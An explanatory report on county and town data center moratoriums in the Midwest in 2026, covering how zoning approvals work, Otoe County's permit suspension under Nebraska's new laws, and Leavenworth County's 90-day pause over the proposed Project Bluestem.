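# County and town data center pauses in Nebraska, Kansas, Minnesota and Wisconsin, May 2026

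## What a data center moratorium is and what a county can stop

In May 2026, the elected boards of Otoe County, Nebraska; Leavenworth County, Kansas; and Wright County, Minnesota, voted to temporarily halt new data centers. A committee in Dane County, Wisconsin, advanced a similar measure, which the county board passed on June 4. In Kansas, Edgerton's city planning commission postponed a decision on one project, and Tonganoxie residents petitioned their city for an 18-month halt.

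### Data centers and the move to farmland

A data center is a building that houses computer servers, along with their power supply and cooling. More than 4,500 were running in the United States in June 2026, including at least 37 in Kansas, according to *Data Centers* (2026), a Kansas Legislative Research Department memo on state policies. A business may keep one on its own premises or rent space in a shared one, and some are small enough to ship as a single unit. A hyperscale data center is a very large one, usually for cloud computing or AI. The memo describes a typical one as a warehouse-sized building with at least 5,000 servers, and the largest cover more than a million square feet.

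Lawmakers who want to target only large data centers often define them by the most electric power they can draw at one moment, measured in megawatts (MW), but the thresholds differ. New York's governor froze state environmental permits in July 2026 for data centers of 50 MW or more (Stan, 2026, *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join in*). Montgomery County, Maryland, chose 25 MW, according to S&P Global, and a Maine bill that the Rockefeller Institute (2026) lists as vetoed would have used 20 MW. A 30 MW data center would therefore count as large in Montgomery County but be exempt from New York's freeze. "Hyperscale" has no fixed legal meaning either, so what a moratorium covers depends on its own definitions.

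AI changed where developers look for land. Cities and their suburbs have long hosted the data centers behind cloud services, but the campuses that companies now build for AI need far more land, energy and water (Tilton, 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*). The Kansas memo cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a typical AI-focused hyperscale data center uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households, and that the larger ones under construction will use 20 times as much. An ordinary distribution line along a county road cannot carry that much power, so a campus this size needs a connection to the high-voltage transmission network, usually through its own substation. Developers therefore look for large tracts with few owners where a transmission line already passes, and a good deal of Midwestern farmland fits that description. A Harvard researcher writing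 in Fortune (2026) put the number of pending proposals nationwide at over 1,000 in June, and Tilton reports that developers plan two-thirds of all new facilities for rural communities.

Tilton found that only a quarter of nearly 700 local restrictions were in rural areas, but she classified whole counties as rural or metropolitan. By that method, Otoe County is the only rural place among the six that acted in May. The other five are in the metropolitan areas of Kansas City, Minneapolis–St. Paul and Madison, even though much of the land in dispute is farmland.

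### How a project gets approved

The details differ from place to place, but a large project usually goes through five steps.

1. The developer secures the land, commonly with an option: it pays the owner for the right to buy at a set price before a set date. This is a private contract, and neighbors may hear nothing of it for months.
2. The developer checks the zoning, the local rules on what may be built where. A zoning ordinance divides the land into districts and lists the uses that each one allows. If the list for that district leaves out data centers, the developer has to ask for a different district or a change to the text.
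3. The developer files an application. Depending on the zoning, it asks for approval of a site plan (the detailed layout of the project), for a special permission, for a rezoning, or for some combination of these.
4. The planning commission, an appointed body, reviews the application. For a rezoning or a special permission there is a public hearing, and this is often the first time that residents see the plans.
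5. The elected board or council votes on the commission's advice. On some matters, site plans among them in certain places, the commission decides by itself. Building permits come afterward.

How much discretion officials have over a project depends on whether the zoning classifies it as a permitted use or a conditional use. A permitted use is one that the zoning already allows. Officials check only whether the plan meets the written standards, such as the distance from the property line or the handling of stormwater, and if it does they have to approve it, however many people object. A conditional use needs a conditional use permit, called a special use permit in some places, which officials grant case by case after a hearing. They can attach conditions, such as a noise limit or a row of trees, and they can refuse the permit if the project fails the tests in the ordinance.

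The difference between a moratorium and a permanent rule change matters most where a county wrote its rules without data centers in mind. In July 2026, commissioners in Lincoln County, Nebraska, voted to require public input and board approval for a data center anywhere in the county's rural areas (Von Kampen, 2026, *County Board shuts down risk of data centers evading permits*). The county changed its permanent rules without stopping anyone from applying.

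### Where a moratorium comes in

A moratorium is a formal, temporary halt on a type of development, in which either the zoning office stops accepting applications (the third step) or the board stops approving them (the fifth). For example, Edmond, Oklahoma, may not accept rezoning or building-permit applications for data centers until June 30, 2027, according to Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*. Developers can still take the first two steps, signing options and talking to the electric utility, during the pause and be ready to file the day it ends. Projects that already have their approvals usually go ahead too. Charlotte, North Carolina, left existing projects alone when it adopted a 150-day moratorium in June, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026).

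Most moratoriums run 6 to 12 months, according to Moratorium Nation (2026), an open dataset of local pauses on data centers and energy projects. The stated purpose is nearly always to write rules. *Siting and Land Use* (Morton, 2026), a law firm's briefing for the industry, lists the usual subjects of those rules: setbacks, noise from backup generators, substation placement, construction traffic, and who pays for grid upgrades. Morton calls the pauses "time-outs" and tells developers to expect rules to change mid-project.

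One reason to adopt a moratorium before anybody has applied is that the old zoning may have no useful rules for a building of this kind, and a county has to judge an application by the rules it has. Another is that in many states a developer who has filed a complete application, or who holds a permit and has started work, gains a right to be judged by the rules in force at that time. States set that point differently, but a pause adopted a week after the application may come too late for the project that prompted it. States also differ on whether and how a county may adopt a moratorium at all. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners twice declined to impose one after doubts about their authority, Morton reports. Boise, Idaho, adopted its moratorium in November 2026 with no applications for large data centers on file, and *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes acting ahead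 of specific projects as a growing habit among local and state governments.

Pauses can lead to different outcomes. Moratorium Nation's *Nebraska Moratoria* (2026) lists the dates for Hitchcock County, Nebraska, which went from a denial to an approval in 2025. On January 21 the county denied one applicant's request for a "data mining" operation. On February 3 it adopted a moratorium on data centers and cryptocurrency mining, to last one year or until new zoning was ready, whichever came first. After a March 17 hearing on new zoning, it made both kinds of project a conditional use in two of its districts. On October 6 it approved a data center for a different applicant. Monterey Park, California, started with a 45-day pause and ended with a permanent ban. Marshalltown, Iowa, set a four-month pause in August 2026, and in November, after more than three hours of debate, its council sent part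 of the proposed rules back to the planning commission.

It is unclear whether these moratoriums slow construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares 2,300 MW of delayed capacity with the 38,000 MW expected to come online in 2027. The delayed total is probably small partly because a county that acts before anyone applies has no project to delay. A count of delayed projects also leaves out developers who saw a moratorium and went to the next county. Stan cites a count by Heatmap News, an energy and climate outlet, of more than 50 canceled data centers by early August, over twice the pace of 2025, although refused rezonings, lawsuits and lost customers can also end projects.

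### Whose land it is

A county board can pause only what it controls, which in most of the Midwest is the unincorporated area, the land outside any city or village. Cities and villages write their own zoning, and a county moratorium does not bind them. When Brown County, Minnesota, adopted a one-year moratorium on November 17, 2026, its zoning director said the county's cities would have to establish their own, according to The Journal's *One year data center moratorium established* (2026). Townships, which Wisconsin calls towns, are subdivisions of a county's rural land. Many have elected boards, but their power over zoning depends on the state. In Michigan, townships have passed data center moratoriums themselves. Elsewhere, the county decides for them or the two share the decision.

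Suppose a developer holds an option on 300 acres of corn beside a transmission line, and the county board has just adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers.

If the field is in a farm district in the county's unincorporated area, where a data center would be a conditional use, the zoning office turns the application away under the moratorium. The developer can then wait, paying to keep its option on the land, or look for another field.

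If the same field were inside the city limit, the county's moratorium would not apply to it. The developer could file with the city immediately, and only the city council could pause the project. A landowner at the edge of a city can ask the city to annex a field, and if the city agrees, its zoning ordinarily replaces the county's.

In the final case, the field is again outside the city, but in an industrial district where the county already lists data centers as a permitted use. Without a moratorium, the county would have to approve a plan that met its written standards. With one, the outcome depends on the moratorium's wording. If the board suspended every application and permit for a data center, the pause covers this project too. If it suspended only conditional use permits and rezonings, the developer can go ahead because the project needs neither. If the industrial district were inside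 the city and the city had no moratorium, the developer would have the easiest path of these cases.

### Moratorium, tabling, petition

Officials and residents in the six places were using three different tools, though news reports in May tended to call them all "pauses". A moratorium is a stop that an elected board places on every project of a certain type until a set date, including projects not yet publicly known.

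Tabling an application means postponing a decision without approving or denying it, as Edgerton's planning commission did. It affects only that project, so the rules stay the same and other developers can still apply. The tabled application is still pending and can return at a later meeting. Tabling may give neighbors a few more weeks, and the commission may just be using it to get missing information from the applicant.

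A petition from residents cannot stop a data center by itself. Signers ask officials to act, as those in Tonganoxie did when they asked their city to adopt a moratorium. Where state law allows, some petitions force a public vote. *Voters across the country reject data centers* (Whalen, 2026) reports that residents in 21 Ohio municipalities turned to ballot measures or referendums in 2026. Greenwood reports that by November 4, voters across the country had decided 47 local measures on data centers and backed tighter controls in 46.

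### The national count

Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban by October 7, 2026, according to Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Other totals are higher or lower depending on what they include. At the end of June, Chang's *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (2026) reported more than 300 since 2023. The great majority were from 2026, and most were in the Midwest and the South.

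## Otoe County, Nebraska: permits suspended for up to a year

Otoe County lies south of Omaha and a little east of Lincoln, the state capital. When its board suspended data center permits on May 19, 2026, no company had publicly announced a data center there. Residents had heard of a proposal with no specified location, and they knew that an energy developer was signing options with local landowners.

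### The Google proposal and the land options

In March, the nonprofit newsroom Flatwater Free Press revealed the proposal in *Google proposes Nebraska data center requiring more power than all of Lincoln*. The newsroom had obtained documents from a private meeting held in January by a public power district, one of the publicly owned utilities that supply electricity in Nebraska. Under the plan, Tenaska, an energy developer based in Omaha, would power Google's data center from a privately owned gas plant. Tallgrass Energy, a pipeline company, might supply the gas and carry away carbon dioxide captured at the plant. Tallgrass denied involvement, and neither Google nor Tenaska responded to the newsroom's questions. The documents gave 2029 as the earliest opening date but did not specify a site.

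The data center could need 1,000 to 3,000 MW. Lincoln's electric utility needs about 800 MW for its whole service area at the summer peak. Residents later repeated the claim that the data center would need more than three times as much power as Lincoln, which is true only if it needs more than about 2,400 MW. At 1,000 MW, it would need about a quarter more than Lincoln. The gas plant might produce more than twice as much as the state's largest power plant, the 1,365 MW Gerald Gentleman Station.

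Flatwater also searched county deed records and found that Tenaska had been optioning farmland in southeast Nebraska since December under the names of two other companies. By March 11 it had options on more than 2,600 acres in four counties, including nearly 300 in Otoe. By the May vote it had options on at least 1,454 acres in Otoe and close to 4,800 in total.

The evidence that this land was for Google's data center is circumstantial. Rick Wheatley, who owns about 80 acres in Otoe County, told Flatwater that a Tenaska representative approached him in the fall of 2025. The representative said the company wanted about 2,000 acres near a gas pipeline for a plant to power an AI center, then called the center a business park instead. Wheatley turned the offer down. In Gage County, which borders Otoe to the southwest, board member Emily Haxby said a Tenaska representative had described a gas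 plant in the northeast of her county that would serve an industrial park, possibly with a data center. These accounts make a Tenaska power plant in the area a serious prospect, but they don't establish whether Google would be the customer or whether the plant would be in Otoe County or a neighboring one.

### The vote of May 19

The Otoe County board suspended the permits a new data center needs while the county reviews its rules. The pause will last up to a year, commissioner Chuck Cole said in Flatwater Free Press' *A Nebraska county just banned new data centers*. Despite that headline, the board did not ban data centers.

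Civic IQ's *Creation of a Zoning Review Committee* (2026), a notice for companies that sell to local governments, gives the more specific wording of the agenda item, which proposed halting both conditional use permits and building permits for data centers. Because it includes building permits, the pause also covers projects that the zoning already allows.

The same item set up a Zoning Review Committee to review and update the county's planning and zoning regulations on data centers. The committee must deliver a report, and the pause lasts until that report is "completed and acted upon," so the committee cannot end the pause without the board. The item sets no end date, but if Cole's one-year limit holds, the pause will expire around May 19, 2027, even if the committee is still working, unless the board extends it.

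Wynee Benedict of Nebraska City, the county seat, brought the board a long list of concerns, including whether the county had enough water, who would pay for the power and whether a data center would create a heat island, a pocket of warmer air around the buildings. After the vote she told Flatwater that the county needed regulations "on the books prior to a data center coming." She and her neighbors planned to research the effects of data centers and bring their findings to the county when the committee returned with a draft.

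Jim Nemec, another resident, said that the county had turned down a lot of things, almost by reflex, and might need to accept a few. He understood the need for a temporary ban to study the issue, but asked, "Are we sending out the impression that business is closed here?"

Tenaska made the same argument a month later, at a June 16 hearing in Gage County. Eli Waring, one of its associate developers, was the only person to speak against a moratorium, and he warned of the signal it could send to businesses. The company's actions in Otoe give that argument little support so far. Tenaska added options on more than 1,100 acres there between March and May, while residents were already calling for a pause. Its actions after the vote would be a better test, but the acreage figures stop in May.

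### A deadline for county decisions

Jon Cannon, executive director of the Nebraska Association of County Officials, expected more counties to follow Otoe because a new state law makes counties decide on some projects within a set time. Supporters of the law wanted to stop needless delay, but Cannon thought counties would respond by pausing applications, and "not just data centers," until their regulations were in order.

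The law that fits his description is Legislative Bill (LB) 663, which Governor Jim Pillen signed in February. Pillen called it a huge win for the dairy industry and livestock development (Nebraska Governor's Office, *Gov. Pillen Signs Legislation Improving County Zoning Processes for Ag Producers*). But its deadlines apply to every county conditional use permit, whatever the land use, according to Baird Holm's *Nebraska Statute Streamlining County Conditional Use Permits Takes Effect* (2026). Baird Holm, a law firm that represents developers, adds that Cannon's association has confirmed this reading. The law took effect on July 18, two months after Otoe's vote.

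The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 663* (2026) sets the timetable for permit decisions. If a developer files a complete application on August 1, 2026, in a county where the board makes the final decision, the zoning office or planning commission has 30 days to check that nothing is missing, and the commission has 90 days to send the board a recommendation. The board then has 30 days to do its own check and 90 days to decide. If everyone uses all the time available, the deadline falls between late January and late March 2027, depending on whether the 90-day periods include the checks. If the board has not decided by then, the developer gets the permit automatically.

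If a board learns something that materially affects the application, it can require a new application or a further hearing at least 90 days later, after which it has another 90 days to decide.

LB 663 also limits the grounds for refusing an application. Officials must presume that the applicant will comply with local, state and federal requirements unless someone proves otherwise. They must approve the application unless there is factual evidence against it. General worry about wells or electric bills would probably not be enough. But the act also makes a county's decision harder to overturn. Anyone who appeals, whether a neighbor or a rejected developer, needs clear and convincing evidence that the decision was arbitrary, capricious or illegal, or did not follow the county's zoning regulations.

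This timetable gives a county with no data center rules a reason to adopt a moratorium early. Otoe County allowed itself up to a year to write new regulations. Under LB 663, a developer who applied at the start of that year could have a decision, or an automatic permit, before the county finished. A moratorium on accepting applications is meant to keep the LB 663 deadline from starting to run. However, LB 663 does not mention moratoriums, so a developer might still challenge a county that refused to accept an application.

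Some counties face less pressure than this suggests. Nebraska law lets a county grant a conditional use only if its zoning regulations specifically identify that use. A county whose regulations leave out data centers may therefore already have grounds to refuse one, although a developer could argue that the project falls under another listed use. Officials in Clay and Cuming counties said they would deny any application, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Data centers are eyeing Nebraska. Here's how counties are responding* (2026).

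### Private power plants for large customers

A second law, LB 1261, made it easier to build the kind of plant described in the Google documents. Public power districts can use eminent domain to take privately owned power plants for public use, with compensation. Wind and solar projects were already protected from this, but private gas plants were not. Flatwater reported in March, citing the Omaha Public Power District, that private gas plants also could not connect to the grid. A developer therefore had little reason to spend billions of dollars on one.

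Under Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 1261* (2026), utilities may not take a private plant built for one industrial customer whose new demand at a single site exceeds 1,000 MW. That threshold is higher than Lincoln's entire summer peak. The protection comes with several conditions:

- The plant must stand on or next to the customer's site and share its connection point to the grid.
- The Nebraska Power Review Board, the state body that approves power plants, must approve it.
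- The plant's owner needs a long-term contract with the local utility, which keeps its exclusive right to sell electricity to retail customers.
- The industrial customer pays all the costs that its project causes for utilities, including grid upgrades.
- The plant serves only that customer unless the utility agrees otherwise.

The law covers contracts signed by the end of 2031. Pillen's office proposed it. His policy director acknowledged to Flatwater that the companies named in the Google documents, among others, had taken part in the discussions that led to it. He said the office had not drafted it for any single project.

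Supporters said the law would protect ordinary customers. In Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska energy law touted by Gov. Pillen, state leaders as development boost* (2026), Delette Marengo of Tenaska said a power plant could cost up to $3 billion, which her company would pay instead of the public power districts. Pillen said Nebraska already had more than its share of data centers, which he said used 11.5% of its electricity. He distinguished them from "artificial computation centers," which he considered necessary for competing with other countries in AI, but the law does not make this distinction.

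State senator Danielle Conrad of Lincoln spent hours trying to block the bill. She and her colleagues proposed safeguards, including a requirement that data centers recycle their cooling water, but the amendments failed. The bill passed 33–16.

Tenaska's ties to state politicians added to the distrust. The company gave $50,000 to Pillen's reelection campaign on December 30, 2025, around the time it began optioning land. Senator Myron Dorn, whose district includes Gage County, had given Tenaska an option on about 80 acres. He disclosed it only on the day debate on LB 1261 began, after a reporter asked about it, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Nebraska lawmaker among those who optioned land for potential data center project*. State rules did not require him to abstain, and he said he would not, arguing that the bill would benefit the whole state.

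### What data centers must now report

Nebraska had no central record of where its data centers were, who owned them or how much water they used. Legislators addressed this in LB 1010, a broader energy bill that passed 49–0, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Session Review* (2026). The Nebraska Legislature's *LB1010* (2026) requires the owner or operator of a data center with a peak demand of at least 10 MW to report to the state's Department of Water, Energy, and Environment and to a legislative committee by September 30 each year. The report must include the data center's owners and developers, address, size, yearly electricity demand and water use, and any tax exemptions and incentive payments.

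Owners and operators must also pay to decommission the data center and must sign a community benefit agreement with the communities it affects. The section requiring the agreement does not define its required terms, so a county that wants specific ones will have to negotiate for them.

The reports could help Otoe's committee replace guesses about water and power with figures from data centers already running in Nebraska. They will be less useful for learning what Tenaska is planning, because a data center's owner or operator has to report, but a company that holds options on farmland does not.

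LB 1010 also sets requirements for an earlier stage of a project. Customers that want to connect more than 20 MW at one site must pay for a study, make financial commitments for the equipment they need and show the utility that they control the land. The study fee is $50,000 or $1,000 per megawatt, whichever is greater, according to Baird Holm's *Nebraska Legislature Approves Bills Regulating Energy Storage Resources, Data Centers* (2026). The fee for 3,000 MW would be $3 million.

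### From Otoe to twelve counties, and then Cass

Nebraska Public Media contacted all 93 counties and reported on July 2 that eleven had moratoriums: Box Butte, Butler, Custer, Dundy, Furnas, Harlan, Hayes, Johnson, Kearney, Otoe and Seward. Logan County became the twelfth on July 15, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Twelfth Nebraska county temporarily bans data centers* (2026). These lists do not give the order of adoption, so it is unclear from them how many counties followed Otoe's example.

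Twelve was probably an undercount by the end of July. Cherry County approved a six-month moratorium on conditional use permits on July 14 (Wonnenberg, 2026, *How to prevent a data center*). Loup County drew up an unusually strict moratorium that month. Its *Resolution 2026-25 Data Center Moratorium* (2026) covers any facility that can draw 65 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of the state's 10 MW reporting threshold. It stops the county from accepting, processing, reviewing or approving applications, including those for building permits and certificates of occupancy.

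Events partly bore out Cannon's forecast. Logan's moratorium lasts 12 months and also covers wind, solar and cryptocurrency mining, which is the kind of wide pause he predicted. But the county clerk said the reason was that the comprehensive plan and zoning regulations, which did not yet address data centers, were being rewritten. She did not mention the new deadline. Seward County was considering a six-month moratorium in June with no data center planned there, according to *'A lot of investigation needs to happen'* (DaSilva, 2026). The link to state law is clearer in Gage County, where residents feared that LB 663 and the 2031 cutoff in LB 1261 would together rush decisions.

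In Cass County, planning commissioners had been working on data center regulations since the spring. A member raised LB 663 at their May 11 meeting, according to Cass County's *PC May 11 2026 Minutes* (2026). A residents' opposition group, Cass County Data Center Watch, asked the commission to pause its work on the regulations. In July the commission recommended regulations and a moratorium because its members thought the county needed more time for research, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Cass County moves closer to moratorium on data centers*. On August 11 the county board voted 5–0 to stop issuing data center permits for 12 months and postponed the draft regulations until September 22, according to KLKN-TV's *Cass County Board of Commissioners unanimously vote for data center moratorium*.

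Gage County had no moratorium in place in July, although 3 News Now's *Cass County leaders are weighing a moratorium on data center regulations* listed it among the counties that did. The county's planning commission had unanimously recommended an 18-month moratorium on June 16, but only the Board of Supervisors could adopt it. Nebraska Public Media reported in mid-July that the county was still waiting for that vote. On July 22, Schlotterbeck (2026) reported in *Gage County supervisors urged to schedule data center hearing* that residents were pressing the supervisors to set a hearing date. The moratorium was still only a proposal when the hearing took place on September 2, according to Eriksen (2026) in *Gage County holds public hearing about possible moratorium on data centers*. No record of a later vote to adopt it has surfaced, so Gage does not belong on the list of counties with a moratorium.

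All four counties where Tenaska optioned land at least considered a moratorium. The acreage in the table comes from Flatwater's May count.

| County | Acres under option | County's response |
|---|---:|---|
| Gage | At least 1,509 | Planning commission recommended 18 months; no adoption on record |
| Otoe | At least 1,454 | Moratorium of up to a year, May 19 |
| Cass | At least 1,123 | 12-month moratorium, August 11 |
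| Lancaster | Nearly 680 | Task force in place of a moratorium |

### Counties and cities that chose another course

In late August, the board of Lancaster County, which surrounds Lincoln, was considering a 12-month moratorium on data centers. According to the proposed resolution, the county's zoning did not specifically address them (Stanton, 2026, *Lancaster County Considers Data Center Moratorium*). Two weeks later the county created a 13-member task force, which is to recommend regulations by the end of the year (Breen, 2026, *Lancaster County creates data center task force*). The task force replaced the proposed moratorium (Adcox, 2026, *Lancaster County Data Center Task Force Replaces Proposed Moratorium*).

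In *'Important for us to get this right'* (Adams, 2026), Lancaster County Commissioner Christa Yoakum said it was better to decide what fits the county "before we have one proposed." Supporters of a pause in Otoe gave much the same reason, but Lancaster let developers keep applying while it wrote its rules. Lancaster's short timetable reduces the risk of doing so. Its task force should finish before the LB 663 deadlines expire for an application filed in the fall, although the board would still have to adopt the new rules.

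Lincoln County, which is in western Nebraska and does not include the city of Lincoln, rejected a moratorium 3–2 on June 8. Peck (2026) reported that much of the debate was about whether the county's existing regulations were good enough to judge a project. The commissioners voted against a moratorium again in mid-July, according to Nebraska Public Media. A week later they instead made board approval a permanent requirement in rural areas, and they ratified that vote on July 27, Von Kampen reported. Madison County had made a similar change in May by requiring a special permit. Without a pause, both counties must decide on each application within LB 663's time limit.

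Holt County, in the northeast, has no specific rules for data centers, and its zoning administrator, Marv Fritz, told Nebraska Public Media that he was open to anything that would help the county grow. Keith County's administrator, Cody Fenwick, was planning for data centers in a new comprehensive plan because, he said, "You cannot stop a legal activity, but you can regulate it."

Cities made their own decisions about data centers. Kearney approved a 368 MW data center campus. The city is in Buffalo County, not in Kearney County, the county to the south that has a moratorium. Lincoln decided to cap data center expansion to save water and electricity for future neighborhoods and businesses, Breen reports in *Lincoln draws the line at 1 data center. Here's why*.

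Pillen, whose office had proposed LB 1261, also became more cautious about data centers over the summer. On July 20 he signed an executive order regulating data center projects (Perez, 2026, *Nebraska Governor Pillen signs executive order regulating data center projects*). At the same time, he ended tax breaks for data centers but urged Nebraskans not to "overreact" (Reyes, 2026, *Pillen ends data center tax breaks but urges Nebraskans not to 'overreact'*). In August he created a statewide task force on data centers (Hayworth, 2026, *Governor creates task force in Nebraska to process through data center issues*).

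### Otoe County since the vote

No report or draft regulations from Otoe's Zoning Review Committee had appeared by early December 2026, more than six months into the pause. There is also no record of the board ending the pause early, so it was apparently still in force. If the one-year limit holds, the county has until about May 19, 2027, to finish the report and act on it. After that date, LB 663 would apply to any data center application, and without new rules the county would have to judge applications under the existing regulations, which the committee was supposed to update.

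## Leavenworth County, Kansas: a 90-day moratorium and what followed

Leavenworth County is on the northwestern edge of the Kansas City area. Its elected county commission already knew about Project Bluestem, a hyperscale data center proposed for ranch land south of the small city of Tonganoxie, when it adopted a 90-day moratorium on May 13, 2026. The moratorium expired in August, before the county had finished writing its data center rules, and the developer filed an application within nine days. The commission adopted a second moratorium in early September and approved the rules on December 2, but neither binds the application filed between the two moratoriums.

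### Project Bluestem

The developer, Cloverleaf Infrastructure, is a Houston company that prepares land for technology companies that run data centers. It was about two and a half years old in the spring of 2026. According to *Proposed data centers near Tonganoxie, De Soto raise slew of questions* (Heimsoth, 2026), Cloverleaf first secures local approvals and a power supply for a site, then looks for a company to build and operate the data center. It has worked with Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others.

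The site is Tailgate Ranch, near an Interstate 70 interchange about 15 miles from Lawrence. Reports in the spring put it at about 1,000 acres. Kaminski (2026), in *Kansas livestock producers, Leavenworth County join movement to restrict data center development*, put it at 1,100 acres in December. The ranch is on unincorporated land, so the county decides its zoning.

Aaron Bilyeu, Cloverleaf's chief development officer, told Heimsoth that the data center could need up to 1.2 gigawatts, almost as much as San Francisco uses. He said the company would not be sure of that figure until it confirmed it with the utility, Evergy. He expected a data center using that much power to have a couple of million square feet of buildings.

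In August, Lawrence Journal-World's *Leavenworth Co. officials reverse course, slow down on data center* (2026) gave a much smaller number, describing a "massive 600-watt data center." The newspaper must have meant 600 megawatts (MW), which is the size listed for Bluestem by Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects. But the same article also repeats Cloverleaf's figure of 1.2 gigawatts (1,200 MW). The lower number may describe a first phase or an earlier plan. For the project's maximum size, 1,200 MW is the better figure because it comes from the developer, although no public confirmation from Evergy has surfaced.

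The plan also includes a power plant. In May, Heimsoth reported only that Evergy would supply the electricity. In September, Tonganoxie Mirror's *Residents pack fairgrounds building, voice strong opposition to proposed data center* (2026) described a data center and a power plant on the same land, as Kaminski did in December. Neither of the later articles gives the plant's fuel or output, which would largely determine how much noise and air pollution it adds.

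Cloverleaf says the data center will use closed-loop cooling, which circulates the same liquid through the pipes for years. Bilyeu expected to fill the system once, with 50,000 to 60,000 gallons, and said daily water use would then be similar to an office building's. Heimsoth reported that the finished project could employ more than 200 people full time, nearly double the jobs the Hill's Pet Nutrition plant in Tonganoxie created when it opened.

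### The session of March 18

County commissioners questioned Cloverleaf on March 18 in a public work session that lasted nearly six hours. Commissioner Mike Stieben, who became the project's most persistent critic on the board, described the session a week later in the local newspaper. According to his article, *Commissioner discusses data center work session* (Stieben, 2026), the speakers came from Cloverleaf, Evergy, the Kansas Department of Commerce, the state's utility regulator and the Kansas chapter of the Sierra Club. The county had invited Tonganoxie's city officials, but they did not attend. Most of the residents who spoke opposed the project.

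Cloverleaf's representatives said they wanted openness and did not ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. They would not discuss their profit margins. They agreed that Senate Bill 98, a 2025 state law that exempts large data centers from sales tax for 20 years, had been critical to their interest in Kansas.

They also did not name the company that would use the data center, which Stieben took as a sign that the promised transparency was an illusion. Cloverleaf's business model suggests that it may simply not have had a customer yet. Even then, the county would have to decide on the zoning without knowing who would run the data center for the next few decades, or whether that company would keep Cloverleaf's promises.

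The two sides also disagreed about how far along the project was. Stieben told Ledonne that it was "well beyond its preliminary phases" (*Hyperscale data center proposed in Tonganoxie*), while Cloverleaf's website called it conceptual. Cloverleaf had filed nothing with the county, but it had chosen the land and launched a project website. KCUR, a Kansas City public radio station, later confirmed that the land was under contract.

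After the session, Stieben called for a moratorium so the county could study how data centers would affect electric rates, water and the area's rural character. He complained that the day had mostly presented the views of developers and promoters. The Sierra Club was there, which weakens his complaint a little, but none of the speakers he listed came from a community with a large data center already running, and he most wanted to hear from people in those communities.

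### Ninety days, compared with other Kansas counties

The commission adopted the moratorium 3–2 on May 13, KSHB 41 reported. It covered data center applications in the county's unincorporated areas. Rebecca Davis, a community organizer in Tonganoxie, told the station that the moratorium was not about being for or against the project but about "being informed and having regulations in place." Residents were also petitioning the city of Tonganoxie for a separate moratorium.

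Leavenworth County's 90-day moratorium was short by Kansas standards. Moratorium Nation's *Kansas Moratoria* (2026) lists eight counties with a pause in force in April. The table shows the seven counties whose pause length is clear, with any extensions up to that point, and adds Leavenworth.

| County | Adopted | Length of the data center pause |
|---|---|---|
| McPherson | August 4, 2025 | To March 1, 2026; extended to December 1, 2026 |
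| Harvey | January 13, 2026 | To January 1, 2029 |
| Sedgwick | January 14, 2026 | To April 17, 2026; extended to June 11, 2026 |
| Kingman | February 9, 2026 | 18 months |
| Brown | March 2, 2026 | 18 months, or until the county adopts regulations |
| Marion | March 2, 2026 | To June 1, 2026 |
| Saline | March 17, 2026 | Apparently one year |
| Leavenworth | May 13, 2026 | 90 days |

Saline County's moratorium pauses data centers for one year. Its three-year total counts one year each for data centers, nuclear power and hydrogen facilities. Harvey County chose a data center pause of nearly three years. It had no application on file, and it told its planners to review the comprehensive plan and the development code. Its commissioners can end the pause early.

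Sedgwick County, which includes Wichita, is the closest comparison because it also started with a 90-day pause. Energy companies had been acquiring land in the western part of the county, but nobody had applied to build a data center. The pause was due to end on April 17 (Sedgwick County, 2026), but on March 4, more than six weeks earlier, commissioners voted unanimously to extend it to June 11. Leavenworth's commissioners voted on an extension only five days before theirs ended.

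The length of a moratorium also determines what happens when a board is divided. Leavenworth's 90-day pause would end unless three commissioners voted to extend it, while an 18-month pause, like those Kingman and Brown adopted, would have continued unless three voted to end it early. The county approved its rules 203 days after the May vote, more than twice as long as the pause it had adopted.

### Drafting the rules

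Much of what is publicly known about the drafting comes from short summaries of the county's meetings published by Govly, a service for companies that sell to governments. The summaries appear to be machine-written, and two misspell Tonganoxie, so they are weaker evidence than signed minutes.

The commissioners worked through a draft on June 10. Govly's *BOCC WS Meeting for June 10, 2026* (2026) lists these points, among others:

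- **Noise:** The commissioners lowered the proposed limit from 85 to 75 decibels, measured at the property line. A drop of 10 decibels means a tenth of the sound power, though most people hear it as roughly half as loud. A vacuum cleaner in the same room makes about 75 decibels.
- **Backup generators:** Diesel generators would have to meet Tier 4 Final, the strictest federal emissions standard for engines of this kind.
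- **Utilities:** The applicant would need letters from local utilities confirming that they could serve the site.
- **Cooling:** Data centers would use closed-loop systems to save water.
- **Inspections:** Outside inspectors would check compliance, and the applicant would pay them.

The draft also dealt with setbacks, screening, lighting and renewable energy credits.

At a regular meeting listed for the same day, residents asked for 90 days of further study and expert testimony. The commissioners noted that the existing moratorium would expire on August 10 and left it unchanged, according to Govly's *BOCC Meeting for June 10, 2026* (2026). They also discussed holding an advisory election and how hard it was to regulate data centers with so little local expertise. The planning commission had not yet held its hearings, and an extension would have given it more time.

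The draft then went to the planning commission. On July 8 its members discussed definitions for small, medium and large data centers, which would let the county set stricter requirements for a campus like Bluestem than for a single small building. They debated noise limits, setbacks and whether to include battery storage, but Govly's *PC Meeting for July 8, 2026* (2026) gives no figures for these. They also discussed requiring a development agreement, a project-specific contract between the county and the developer, with outside inspections and penalties for violations.

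### The failed extension and the outgoing commissioners

On August 5, Stieben proposed extending the moratorium on applications through January 31, 2027, and Mike Smith seconded the motion. It failed 3–2. Vanessa Reid, Willie Dove and Jeff Culbertson voted against it, according to *Leavenworth County Commission lifts moratorium on data center by 3-2 vote* (Linenberger, 2026). Despite the headline, the commission did not have to lift the moratorium, because it would expire on its own.

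Stieben and Smith chose the end of January because new members would take three of the commission's five seats in mid-January. They would then have about two weeks before the extended moratorium ended. Stieben wanted to prevent "lame-duck" decisions by officials serving out their last months.

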